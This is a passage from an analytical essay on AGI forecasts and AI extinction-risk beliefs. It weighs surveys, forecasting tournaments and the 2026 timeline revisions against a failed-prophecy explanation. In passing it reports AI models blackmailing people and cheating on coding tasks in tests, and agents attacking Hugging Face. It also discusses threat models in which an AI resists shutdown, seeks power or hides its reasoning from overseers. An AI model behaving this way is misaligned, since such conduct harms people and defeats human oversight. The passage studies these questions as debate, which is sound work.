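3. People fail to correct those goals, or to keep control, in time.
4. The harm is extreme, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

Benchmark results bear directly only on the premise about capability. When AI's scores on MATH rose much faster than expected, forecasters had reason to think that capable AI was closer, but they learned little about how it would behave. A person might therefore base their AGI dates on this evidence but believe the other premises for different reasons, whether good arguments or loyalty to a group. The critics could be wrong about why AGI dates moved and still be right about why people expect a catastrophe.

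Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how much a date can contribute. Hadshar, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the probabilities he gave to a chain of events by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

- 65% that building sufficiently advanced AI would be possible and affordable
- 80% that people would have strong incentives to build and use it
- 40% that it would be much harder to build AI that never seeks power in unintended ways than to build flawed AI that still looks attractive to use
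- 65% that some of this AI would seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion

These multiply to about 14%. He estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies a chance of just over a third that such damage would grow into one.

Certainty that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 would have raised that 5% only to about 8%. Doubling his 40% for the difficulty of building safe AI would have raised the 5% to 10%, but no mathematics benchmark could have justified that doubling.

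AGI's arrival date matters much more when a risk estimate covers only the near future. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within three years and a 20% chance of causing a disaster soon after it arrives. The chance of a disaster in that period is about 1%. If new evidence raises the chance of AGI within three years to 50%, the chance of a disaster rises to 10%, even though the person thinks AGI is as dangerous as before.

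This helps to explain some of the alarm in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He could have reached that view by expecting AGI sooner, without thinking it any more dangerous. But earlier dates can't explain every high estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Even if he were certain that AGI would arrive within three years, he would have to think it 70% likely to kill everyone.

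### Did researchers' fears move with their dates?

The AI Impacts surveys offer a direct comparison. In one question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers should therefore reflect what they think HLMI would do, whenever it comes.

The median probability that respondents gave the worst outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, the largest shift in that date that these surveys recorded. However, the median can miss small changes when people answer in round numbers. Many respondents could have become slightly more worried without raising their answer from 5% to 10%.

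In 2023 the team also asked about extinction in three other ways. One group gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. A third version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". AI Impacts reports these results:

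| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The last answer is inconsistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine. This small change in wording affected the median more than a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

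Giving disaster a 5% chance is also very different from expecting it, and most researchers who take the possibility seriously do not expect it. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Their answers suggest that they had reasons for concern besides dates. The survey team showed some respondents computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI's goals may not match human values and that a capable AI will try to keep itself running and acquire resources. AI Impacts reports that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 5% said it wasn't a real problem. These respondents mostly didn't expect HLMI soon, but they could accept Russell's argument because it seemed sound, and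 it would be equally sound if HLMI were a century away.

Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. People can also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misinformation, without expecting extinction.

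### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about these risks could persuade one another. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

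The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully about opposing views, but someone who predicts opinions well can still be bad at predicting the future.

Hadshar gives the median forecasts. Extinction here means AI reduces the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe means it kills more than 10% of people within five years. The third row gives the tournament forecasts of the participants who later answered a follow-up survey, and the last row gives their survey answers.

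| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2100, follow-up group | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, follow-up group | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In the follow-up group, the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived, rather than when it would arrive.

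The teams' written arguments fit this, because they were about questions that no AI benchmark from 2022 could have settled. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also thought people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems. Their opponents replied that people would hand over control because it would be much more efficient, and that an AI might attack first to avoid being switched off.

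In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

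This is some of the best evidence for a mild version of the dissonance reading, because it concerns the people with the strongest fears. But the extreme long-range forecasts have a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive mid-century and be very dangerous should expect ordinary events before then and terrible ones afterwards. Nobody suggests that the superforecasters were protecting a prophecy, yet they were also hard to persuade.

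The format probably made persuasion harder. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts who took part may not have been typical either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. Social influence could have raised the experts' estimates, or people who already feared such disasters could have joined the movement because of that fear.

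Very small probabilities also need caution. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

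### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. The experts did better than the superforecasters on four AI benchmarks, giving the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which AI achieved in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

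Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in 2022 this tendency happened to make AI experts' forecasts more accurate.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy was almost unrelated to concern about long-term risks. Their record on near-term forecasts therefore can't settle who is right about extinction.

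The superforecasters' poor results on AI suggest that they should expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. By their own figures, however, an earlier date would make only a limited difference to their fears. Even if the follow-up group became certain of AGI by 2070, they would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, half of what the experts had estimated without that assumption.

### Less time to make AI safe

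People who fear AI can reply that an earlier AGI is more dangerous. If safety research takes time, an earlier date leaves less time for it, and people are more likely to fail to correct an AI's goals. One argument Hadshar reports from the tournament is that safety isn't progressing as fast as AI development.

Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of working out how to make AGI safe. Starting in 2023, the chance that they still don't know how when AGI arrives is 32% if it arrives in 2060 and 48% if it arrives in 2047. The earlier date would raise the danger by half, even though AI's goals were just as hard to get right and the possible harm was no worse. A researcher who had put the risk at 5% should then put it at about 7.5%, but might still write 5% in a survey. The steady medians in the AI Impacts surveys are therefore compatible with a modest effect of this kind.

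This reply's weak point is its assumption that progress in safety research depends mainly on the number of years available. Researchers may learn more from one year with an advanced system than from ten years without one, and they may get more money and attention when AGI seems close. Some tournament participants also thought that AI would help with safety research. If these factors matter most, an earlier date reduces safety less than the example suggests.

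Time pressure is a good reason to worry more when a date moves earlier, but how much more also depends on why it moved. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in November 2026 because they thought AI was already speeding up AI research. If they are right, each generation of AI may follow the last more quickly, leaving people less time to find faults in one before the next arrives. Cotra's ten-year revision in 2022, by contrast, came mostly from thinking and discussion, and gave no comparable reason to expect a faster final stage.

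### Can anyone refute the claim before AGI arrives?

A claim about what superintelligent AI will do is hard to test before such AI exists. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that this is a serious fault in the case for catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize and have an interest in the question, since their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

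Barnett and colleagues are responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory like this is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They call the book's method "more theology than science" because it uses parables and long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist.

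Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing AI, listing six kinds of bad behaviour. For example, Claude models blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and a version of Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviours, so these cases are better evidence that AI picks up human drives than that it has alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

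*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., replies to Mechanize Work's essay almost line by line. S.K. points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which no human drive obviously explains, and says that Grok's outburst followed a badly written instruction from its own developers rather than an attempt to trick it. S.K. also argues that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

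That last point is S.K.'s best. If AI acquired the worst human motives along with superhuman abilities, people could still lose control of it, so whether its drives are human or alien matters less than both sides suggest. Both theories are also very flexible. Humans have done so many terrible things that almost any misconduct by an AI would fit the theory that its drives are human.

The argument about friendly behaviour is more important. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. They say the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

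Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, but they should still give good behaviour some weight. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of attempting blackmail in a test if it has dangerous goals and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Seeing blackmail then doubles the odds of dangerous goals, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). The second change is smaller, but it should add up over many independent tests. Someone who counted every blackmail attempt but ignored every test without one would respond to evidence in only one direction.

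Barnett and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They say that the theory can't be tested, but also that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever see. If the absence of plots counts against the theory, then the theory can be tested. Their real complaint seems to be that Yudkowsky and Soares won't accept the results. S.K. answers that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so even an AI that wanted to would have little reason to try. That answer is fair for now, but it weakens as AI becomes more capable.

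The deepest disagreement is about whether people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to take over the world, because nobody will get a second chance. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, in which AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over, and think people will find and fix problems along the way. They point out that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

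S.K. replies with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where developers also improve their systems step by step but miss a dangerous change because they can't read the AI's reasoning. A scenario can show only that such a failure is conceivable, but this one suggests checking in advance whether AI systems still reason in plain English that honestly reflects their thinking. S.K. notes that its writers expected a better outcome if they did.

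Other parts of the argument can also be tested before AGI arrives. Developers can check whether an AI keeps its intended goals in unfamiliar situations, whether it behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being watched, and whether fixing one fault prevents similar ones. METR's August 2026 report on AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, concerns how agents behave and whether people can contain them. A single incident can't show what a far more capable AI would do, but a long record with many such incidents, or none, should change people's estimates of the risk.

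No experiment can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The strongest predictions of catastrophe will have failed if AGI arrives and people remain in control of it for decades. A predicted date that passes without AGI disproves only the forecast of that date.

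## Can the failed-prophecy model explain earlier dates?

Critics who think commitment and group support sustain AI risk belief can explain the earlier dates in four ways. They can say that the failed-prophecy model doesn't cover forecasts whose dates haven't arrived, or that believers always grow more expectant when events seem to prove them right. They can also say that forecasters have replaced AGI with easier milestones, or that people in a close community copy one another and benefit from a sense of urgency.

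### No date had passed

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter's 1956 theory is about what people do after events refute a belief. When AI researchers moved their median date for HLMI from 2060 to 2047, the old date was still 37 years away. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave up dates that were years in the future. The theory makes no prediction about such changes, so they can't count against it.

This defence is correct, but a theory that doesn't apply to people whose forecasts are still open can't explain why they expect AGI soon or why they fear it. Critics could still apply it to forecasts that have failed, such as Musk's for the end of 2025, but they would have to show that the forecaster then became more certain or tried harder to recruit others.

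The dissonance reading goes further than the 1956 theory because it is meant to explain what keeps people believing now, whatever the evidence and before any refutation. Its defenders therefore can't say that the earlier dates fall outside its scope, and they need one of the other explanations to account for them.

### Signs that seem to confirm the belief

Religious believers respond to events too. The Millerites grew more confident when they thought Litch's forecast about the Ottoman Empire had come true, and Strandberg's Rapture Index rises and falls with the news. A critic can say that ChatGPT made AGI forecasters more confident, as the Ottoman crisis had made the Millerites. This explanation fits the timing of the shift to earlier dates and doesn't require a failed prediction.

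But people who change their dates because of an event are treating it as evidence, so this explanation contradicts the claim that evidence makes no difference. The question is then whether they read the evidence correctly. The Millerites didn't, since the Ottoman Empire lasted another 82 years after they said it had fallen. AGI forecasters have a better case, because AI passed tests that sceptics had expected it to fail.

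Critics could argue instead that believers notice the signs they expect and overlook the others. Suppose four results each double the odds of early AGI and four each halve them. A fair observer's odds would not change, but a believer who overlooks two of the contrary results would end up with odds four times as high, and would move their forecast date earlier even in a year of mixed results.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also reported contrary evidence that year. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August, said such progress might have meant AI succeeding half the time on eight-hour software tasks by then, but this hadn't happened. AI's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared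 with about 210 days historically, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt reported both the faster doubling and the shortfall, though a writer who wanted only confirmation could have left out the shortfall.

### Easier milestones

People who talk about AI timelines can be predicting very different events. Mowshowitz lists several, including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, the moment when people can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. A forecaster could therefore seem to bring AGI closer just by changing which event they are forecasting.

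This has happened to some extent. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, which accounted for roughly a third of the change in his date. In November Lifland and colleagues said in their title that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "after all". They all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely that year, but they were less sure of TED-AI, the project's definition of AGI.

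Readers can easily miss the distinction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) introduces the update by writing that superintelligence is coming. He or she explains the 2027 forecast correctly, but then describes the scene from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Someone skimming the post might think the forecasters had predicted all of this for 2027.

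Different milestones can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviews Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The gap is narrower when both men answer the same question. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that this isn't a huge difference.

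Easier definitions, however, don't explain the large shifts after 2020. AI Impacts used almost identical questions in 2022 and 2023, and Metaculus didn't replace its AGI questions with easier ones. The AI Futures Project's choice of TED-AI may even have made its dates later, since many definitions of AGI require less than top-expert ability at virtually everything.

### The revisions of November 2026

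The argument from social support is the hardest to dismiss, because many people changed their forecasts within a few days of each other. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". Their forecast for 2027 came out on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027.

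Three days later Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

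The next day the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded to the interview in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), saying that he had already been shortening his timelines and that Christiano's comments added "further fuel to this process". By 19 November the story had reached the defence press. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

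These revisions were not independent. Patel cites the METR report, which was also the AI Futures Project's biggest reason for its new dates. He thanks Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and colleagues, for working with him on the essay. Häggström was responding to Christiano and says Christiano's experience and reputation give his words considerable weight.

Shared sources make it easy to count evidence twice. Suppose the METR report is three times as likely to appear if AGI is coming early as if it isn't. A reader who sees the report should triple their odds of early AGI. If they then hear that a respected researcher has become more worried because of the same report, and triple their odds again, they will have multiplied their odds by nine when the evidence only justified tripling them.

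However, listening to an expert can be more than imitation. Christiano may know things that Häggström doesn't, or understand the evidence better. Häggström would be making a mistake only if he gave Christiano's opinion more weight than it deserved as independent evidence, and his post doesn't show whether he did.

Patel also gives reasons that don't depend on METR. He says he changed his mind over three months, mostly before the report came out, and that AI's progress in mathematics was especially important. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which contain so much knowledge from so many fields, weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. In 2026 they began to do this in mathematics.

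Patel argues that AI research suits AI systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians care most about new concepts, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which an AI can test. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His analogy may be wrong, since large training experiments cost far more than checking a proof, but readers can judge the argument for themselves.

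### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's redactions made readers of the METR report rely more on trust. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider can't check whether METR chose the best interpretation.

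Lorica adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. He still finds the central result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later and refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, but said Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions.

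Other figures in Patel's essay come from AI companies. OpenAI reported that the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers were each using over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day by the end of August, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they work, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as leading.

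Group trust could do the most damage when outsiders can't check the evidence. Anyone who moved a date by several years because of the METR report was relying on a small team's judgment, and people who already admired METR probably found this easier. But forecasters routinely trust evaluators who have access to private data. Unlike most prophets, METR gave a range, disclosed the redactions and said how uncertain it was.

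### People who didn't move

Other people read the same evidence and kept later dates. Tadepalli, for example, first endorsed METR's findings and then backed away from them. He also noticed how emotional the reaction was. Some people wrote that the results had made them feel physically ill. Their distress doesn't show that they misread the report, because anyone who sincerely concluded from it that a catastrophe was closer would feel awful.

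A reader called Jim, who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described, asked Patel whether he had a real job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that AI's poor ability to learn makes it less productive. This makes him a weak example of a believer confirming what he had always thought. Jim's experience is also weak evidence about AI research, because AI may be much better at coding experiments than at Jim's job.

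The table compares some of the forecasts from that month.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About 1 in 3 within a year | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Patel | By 2030 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert |
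| Erdil | About 20% before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert |

A community that only repeated its leaders' views wouldn't disagree this much, though the disagreement is mostly about speed. Even Erdil thinks a one-in-five chance is high enough that people need a plan.

### Who gains from urgency?

An earlier date can bring readers to a writer, donations to a safety group and investors to an AI company. Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of technology, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms. Wennerberg describes going to a talk by Marx and asking about the split between people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres, at which the audience laughed. Wennerberg disagrees with Marx about the motive and assumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

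Some incentives in November worked in the opposite direction. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, and the pause he wants would probably cost the company money. Anthropic may benefit if people think its research is accelerating, but White's letter also cites its support for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. If that support is also attributed to self-interest, because the law could protect Anthropic from competitors, then incentives can explain almost anything a company does.

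Incentives also don't easily explain why forecasts change direction. Writers wanted readers and safety groups wanted donations in 2025 too, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. In a comment that summer on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Kokotajlo wrote that it was "really nice, psychologically" to have lengthening timelines again after years of shortening. People aren't always good judges of their own motives, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted an approaching apocalypse.

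Imitation explains earlier dates better, because followers can copy a leader whose forecast moves in either direction. It can explain why a revision spreads quickly and why some people change their forecasts too much, but not why the first person revised theirs. It also fits the AI Impacts surveys poorly, since few of the researchers surveyed had a particular interest in AI's effects on society.

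### The price of explaining either direction

A critic can make the dissonance reading fit the earlier dates, but only by making it harder to test. Suppose that after a period of fast AI progress, a forecast has a 90% chance of moving earlier under the evidence-tracking reading. If the chance is only 10% under the dissonance reading, because committed believers postpone their dates, a move to an earlier date favours evidence-tracking by nine to one. If the dissonance reading instead treats earlier and later dates as equally likely, the same move favours evidence-tracking by only 1.8 to one (90% divided by 50%).

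The table's last column shows what someone should believe after the shift if they thought both readings equally likely before it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of an earlier date on the dissonance reading | Odds for evidence-tracking | Chance that evidence-tracking is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 80% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

The 80% row represents a critic who thinks believers seize on signs. Earlier dates barely weaken this critic's position, but only because the two readings now predict nearly the same thing.

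Allowing for movement in either direction weakens the critic's case even when the dates move later. If forecasters had moved their dates later after 2020 despite rapid progress, a critic who had predicted postponement could have claimed odds of nine to one for the dissonance reading, while one who had allowed either direction could have claimed only five to one (50% divided by 10%).

Small advantages for evidence-tracking also add up over a long record of shifts, which can test a flexible theory in a way that a single shift hardly can. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier before 2025, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, broadly in line with the news. If each move was 90% likely under evidence-tracking and 50% likely under the dissonance reading, the combined odds would be 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 5.8 to one in favor of evidence-tracking. The real odds should be lower,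 because part of the change in 2025 came from rebuilding a model and the moves weren't fully independent.

### What would tell the readings apart?

Revision in both directions is the easiest sign to look for. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update both ways. A commenter on Valentine's post, whose work involves testing language models, describes revisions over a longer period. In the mid-2000s the commenter expected superintelligence around 2035 to 2045, but had moved away from that forecast by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed. The commenter became nervous again after GPT-3 and returned to the original forecast after a version of GPT-3.5. This account is from memory, so it is weaker evidence than the project's dated posts.

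Followers who copy a leader will also revise their forecasts in both directions, so a better test of independence is whether they respond to evidence that their leader ignored. Tadepalli did, so his retreat is stronger evidence of independence than another revision in November would have been.

The size of a revision should also fit the evidence. METR's report implied a much larger speed-up than the AI Futures Project had expected in August, so a big change made sense if METR was right. If later work supports the low end of METR's range, forecasters who follow the evidence should reverse much of November's change. Those who keep the 2027 date and find a new reason for it will look much more like committed believers. Changes have been smaller outside this circle, and when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same experts and superforecasters twice, they raised their expectations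 only modestly.

It helps if forecasters name the signs in advance, as Lifland and Kokotajlo could show they had done when they graded *AI 2027*. Erdil predicted in November 2026 that by the next year AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. He also expected it to control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If AI can do neither by the end of 2027, even his fairly cautious forecast will have been too fast.

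Some replies to Valentine also named signs. One commenter said that if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, they would lower their probability that current methods could lead to superintelligence from about 80% to about 70%. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so this commenter has little reason to lower it. Another said it would be very encouraging if algorithmic progress slowed despite wide use of capable coding tools. METR's estimate suggests the opposite, at least for one company. Strandberg also chose his signs in advance, but he scores them himself, whereas many people can check a proof.

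Agreement from outsiders is useful evidence because they have less reason to defend the belief. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks that many people in AI safety and related communities have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the view seriously. Superforecasters provide better outside evidence because, according to Todd, they were among those who most underestimated recent progress. They have since raised their expectations, but their median date for AGI on the expert panel was still 2047. Outsiders therefore support the shift towards earlier dates much more than they support the date of 2027.

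### A test for January 2028

Some doubters have proposed dates on which people should reconsider. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted to LessWrong by Valentine in mid-2025, suggests that if the situation feels basically the same by January 2028, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a certain level.

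Valentine suspects that some people carry distress from before they could speak, and that talking about doom is a way to get it noticed. When their friends agree that everything is terrible, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they talk about doom more. Valentine offers this only as one plausible mechanism and accepts that the danger from AI may be real, but worries that AGI will always seem close, whatever happens.

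A forecaster who gives superintelligence the same chance every year can produce this effect for a while. But if that chance is one in three, there is only about a 13% chance that five years will pass without superintelligence. If the forecaster still gave one in three after five such years, an observer would have good reason to think the forecaster wasn't learning from experience.

The main objection in the replies was that 2028 was too early. One reader said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so about 80% of the recorded predictions would still be unresolved. Kokotajlo said he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than before. Another reader preferred 2032 or 2034, because rapid growth in AI computing power would probably slow by around 2030. A quiet 2028 would also be weak evidence of how dangerous superintelligence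 would be when it came.

Valentine accepted that 2028 was a poor choice, but worried that waiting another decade could be a way to avoid the question. One commenter predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028, because Valentine would think the community incapable of changing its mind and the community would point out that it had never been sure of AGI by then.

Another reply offered a test that doesn't need a date. The commenter thought that timelines matter more to people emotionally than for planning, while the study of how AI systems work internally matters more for planning. People who spend too much time on timelines would then fit Valentine's account. The commenter guessed that most people in AI safety fit it but a separate group didn't. The test is a good idea, but someone would first have to measure how much attention timelines deserve.

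Valentine's conditions also need refining. Valentine asks whether the situation in 2028 will feel basically as it did in 2025, but AI's mathematical discoveries and the attack on Hugging Face already make that doubtful. Valentine also asks whether there will be more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom, but a real and steadily worsening danger would meet that condition until the catastrophe happened.

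The date has become more useful since November 2026, because some forecasters now expect decisive events in 2027. Suppose someone assigns 50% probability each to a fast view, under which superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a slow view, under which the chance is 5%. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, their confidence in the fast view should fall from 50% to about 17%. A forecaster who moved the date by a few months and stayed just as confident would be doing what Valentine feared.

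This works only if people agree beforehand on what counts as a deliberate slowdown, since the boldest forecasts assume there won't be one. Valentine saw a similar problem in 2025: if the events in *AI 2027* didn't happen, believers could say that the scenario's popularity had prevented them.

### A test for 1 January 2030

In spring 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, predicted that AGI won't exist on 1 January 2030 and won't be imminent then either. The writer cited AI's near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, and its small effect on productivity. The essay also criticised the community, describing people who grew more excited or anxious as they gave one another shorter and shorter estimates of the time until AGI.

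That complaint applies the imitation argument to earlier dates. But the AI Futures Project spent most of the following months moving its dates later. If imitation were the whole explanation, the dates should have kept getting earlier.

Readers disputed the evidence from the puzzles. One noted that the best scores had risen from 0.8% to 4% in about a year. The writer answered that fast growth from a tiny base means little unless it continues, just as someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow won't keep doubling. Another reader said that test designers choose problems that current models fail, so a low score on a new test is weak evidence. A third was willing to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed effects.

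The puzzles are now a weaker reason for doubt, because GPT-6 Astra scored far above zero on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series. The economic argument has held up better so far.

Sceptics can reasonably treat failures as more important than successes. One on the same forum used chess as an example: a computer that can't play competently is clearly not close to AGI, but one that can may be no closer. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of passing some test if AGI is near and a 60% chance if AGI is far away. Failing would divide the odds that AGI is near by 40, while passing would multiply them by only 1.65. But passing five such independent tests would multiply the odds by about 12, so sceptics can't dismiss every success just because each one is weak evidence.

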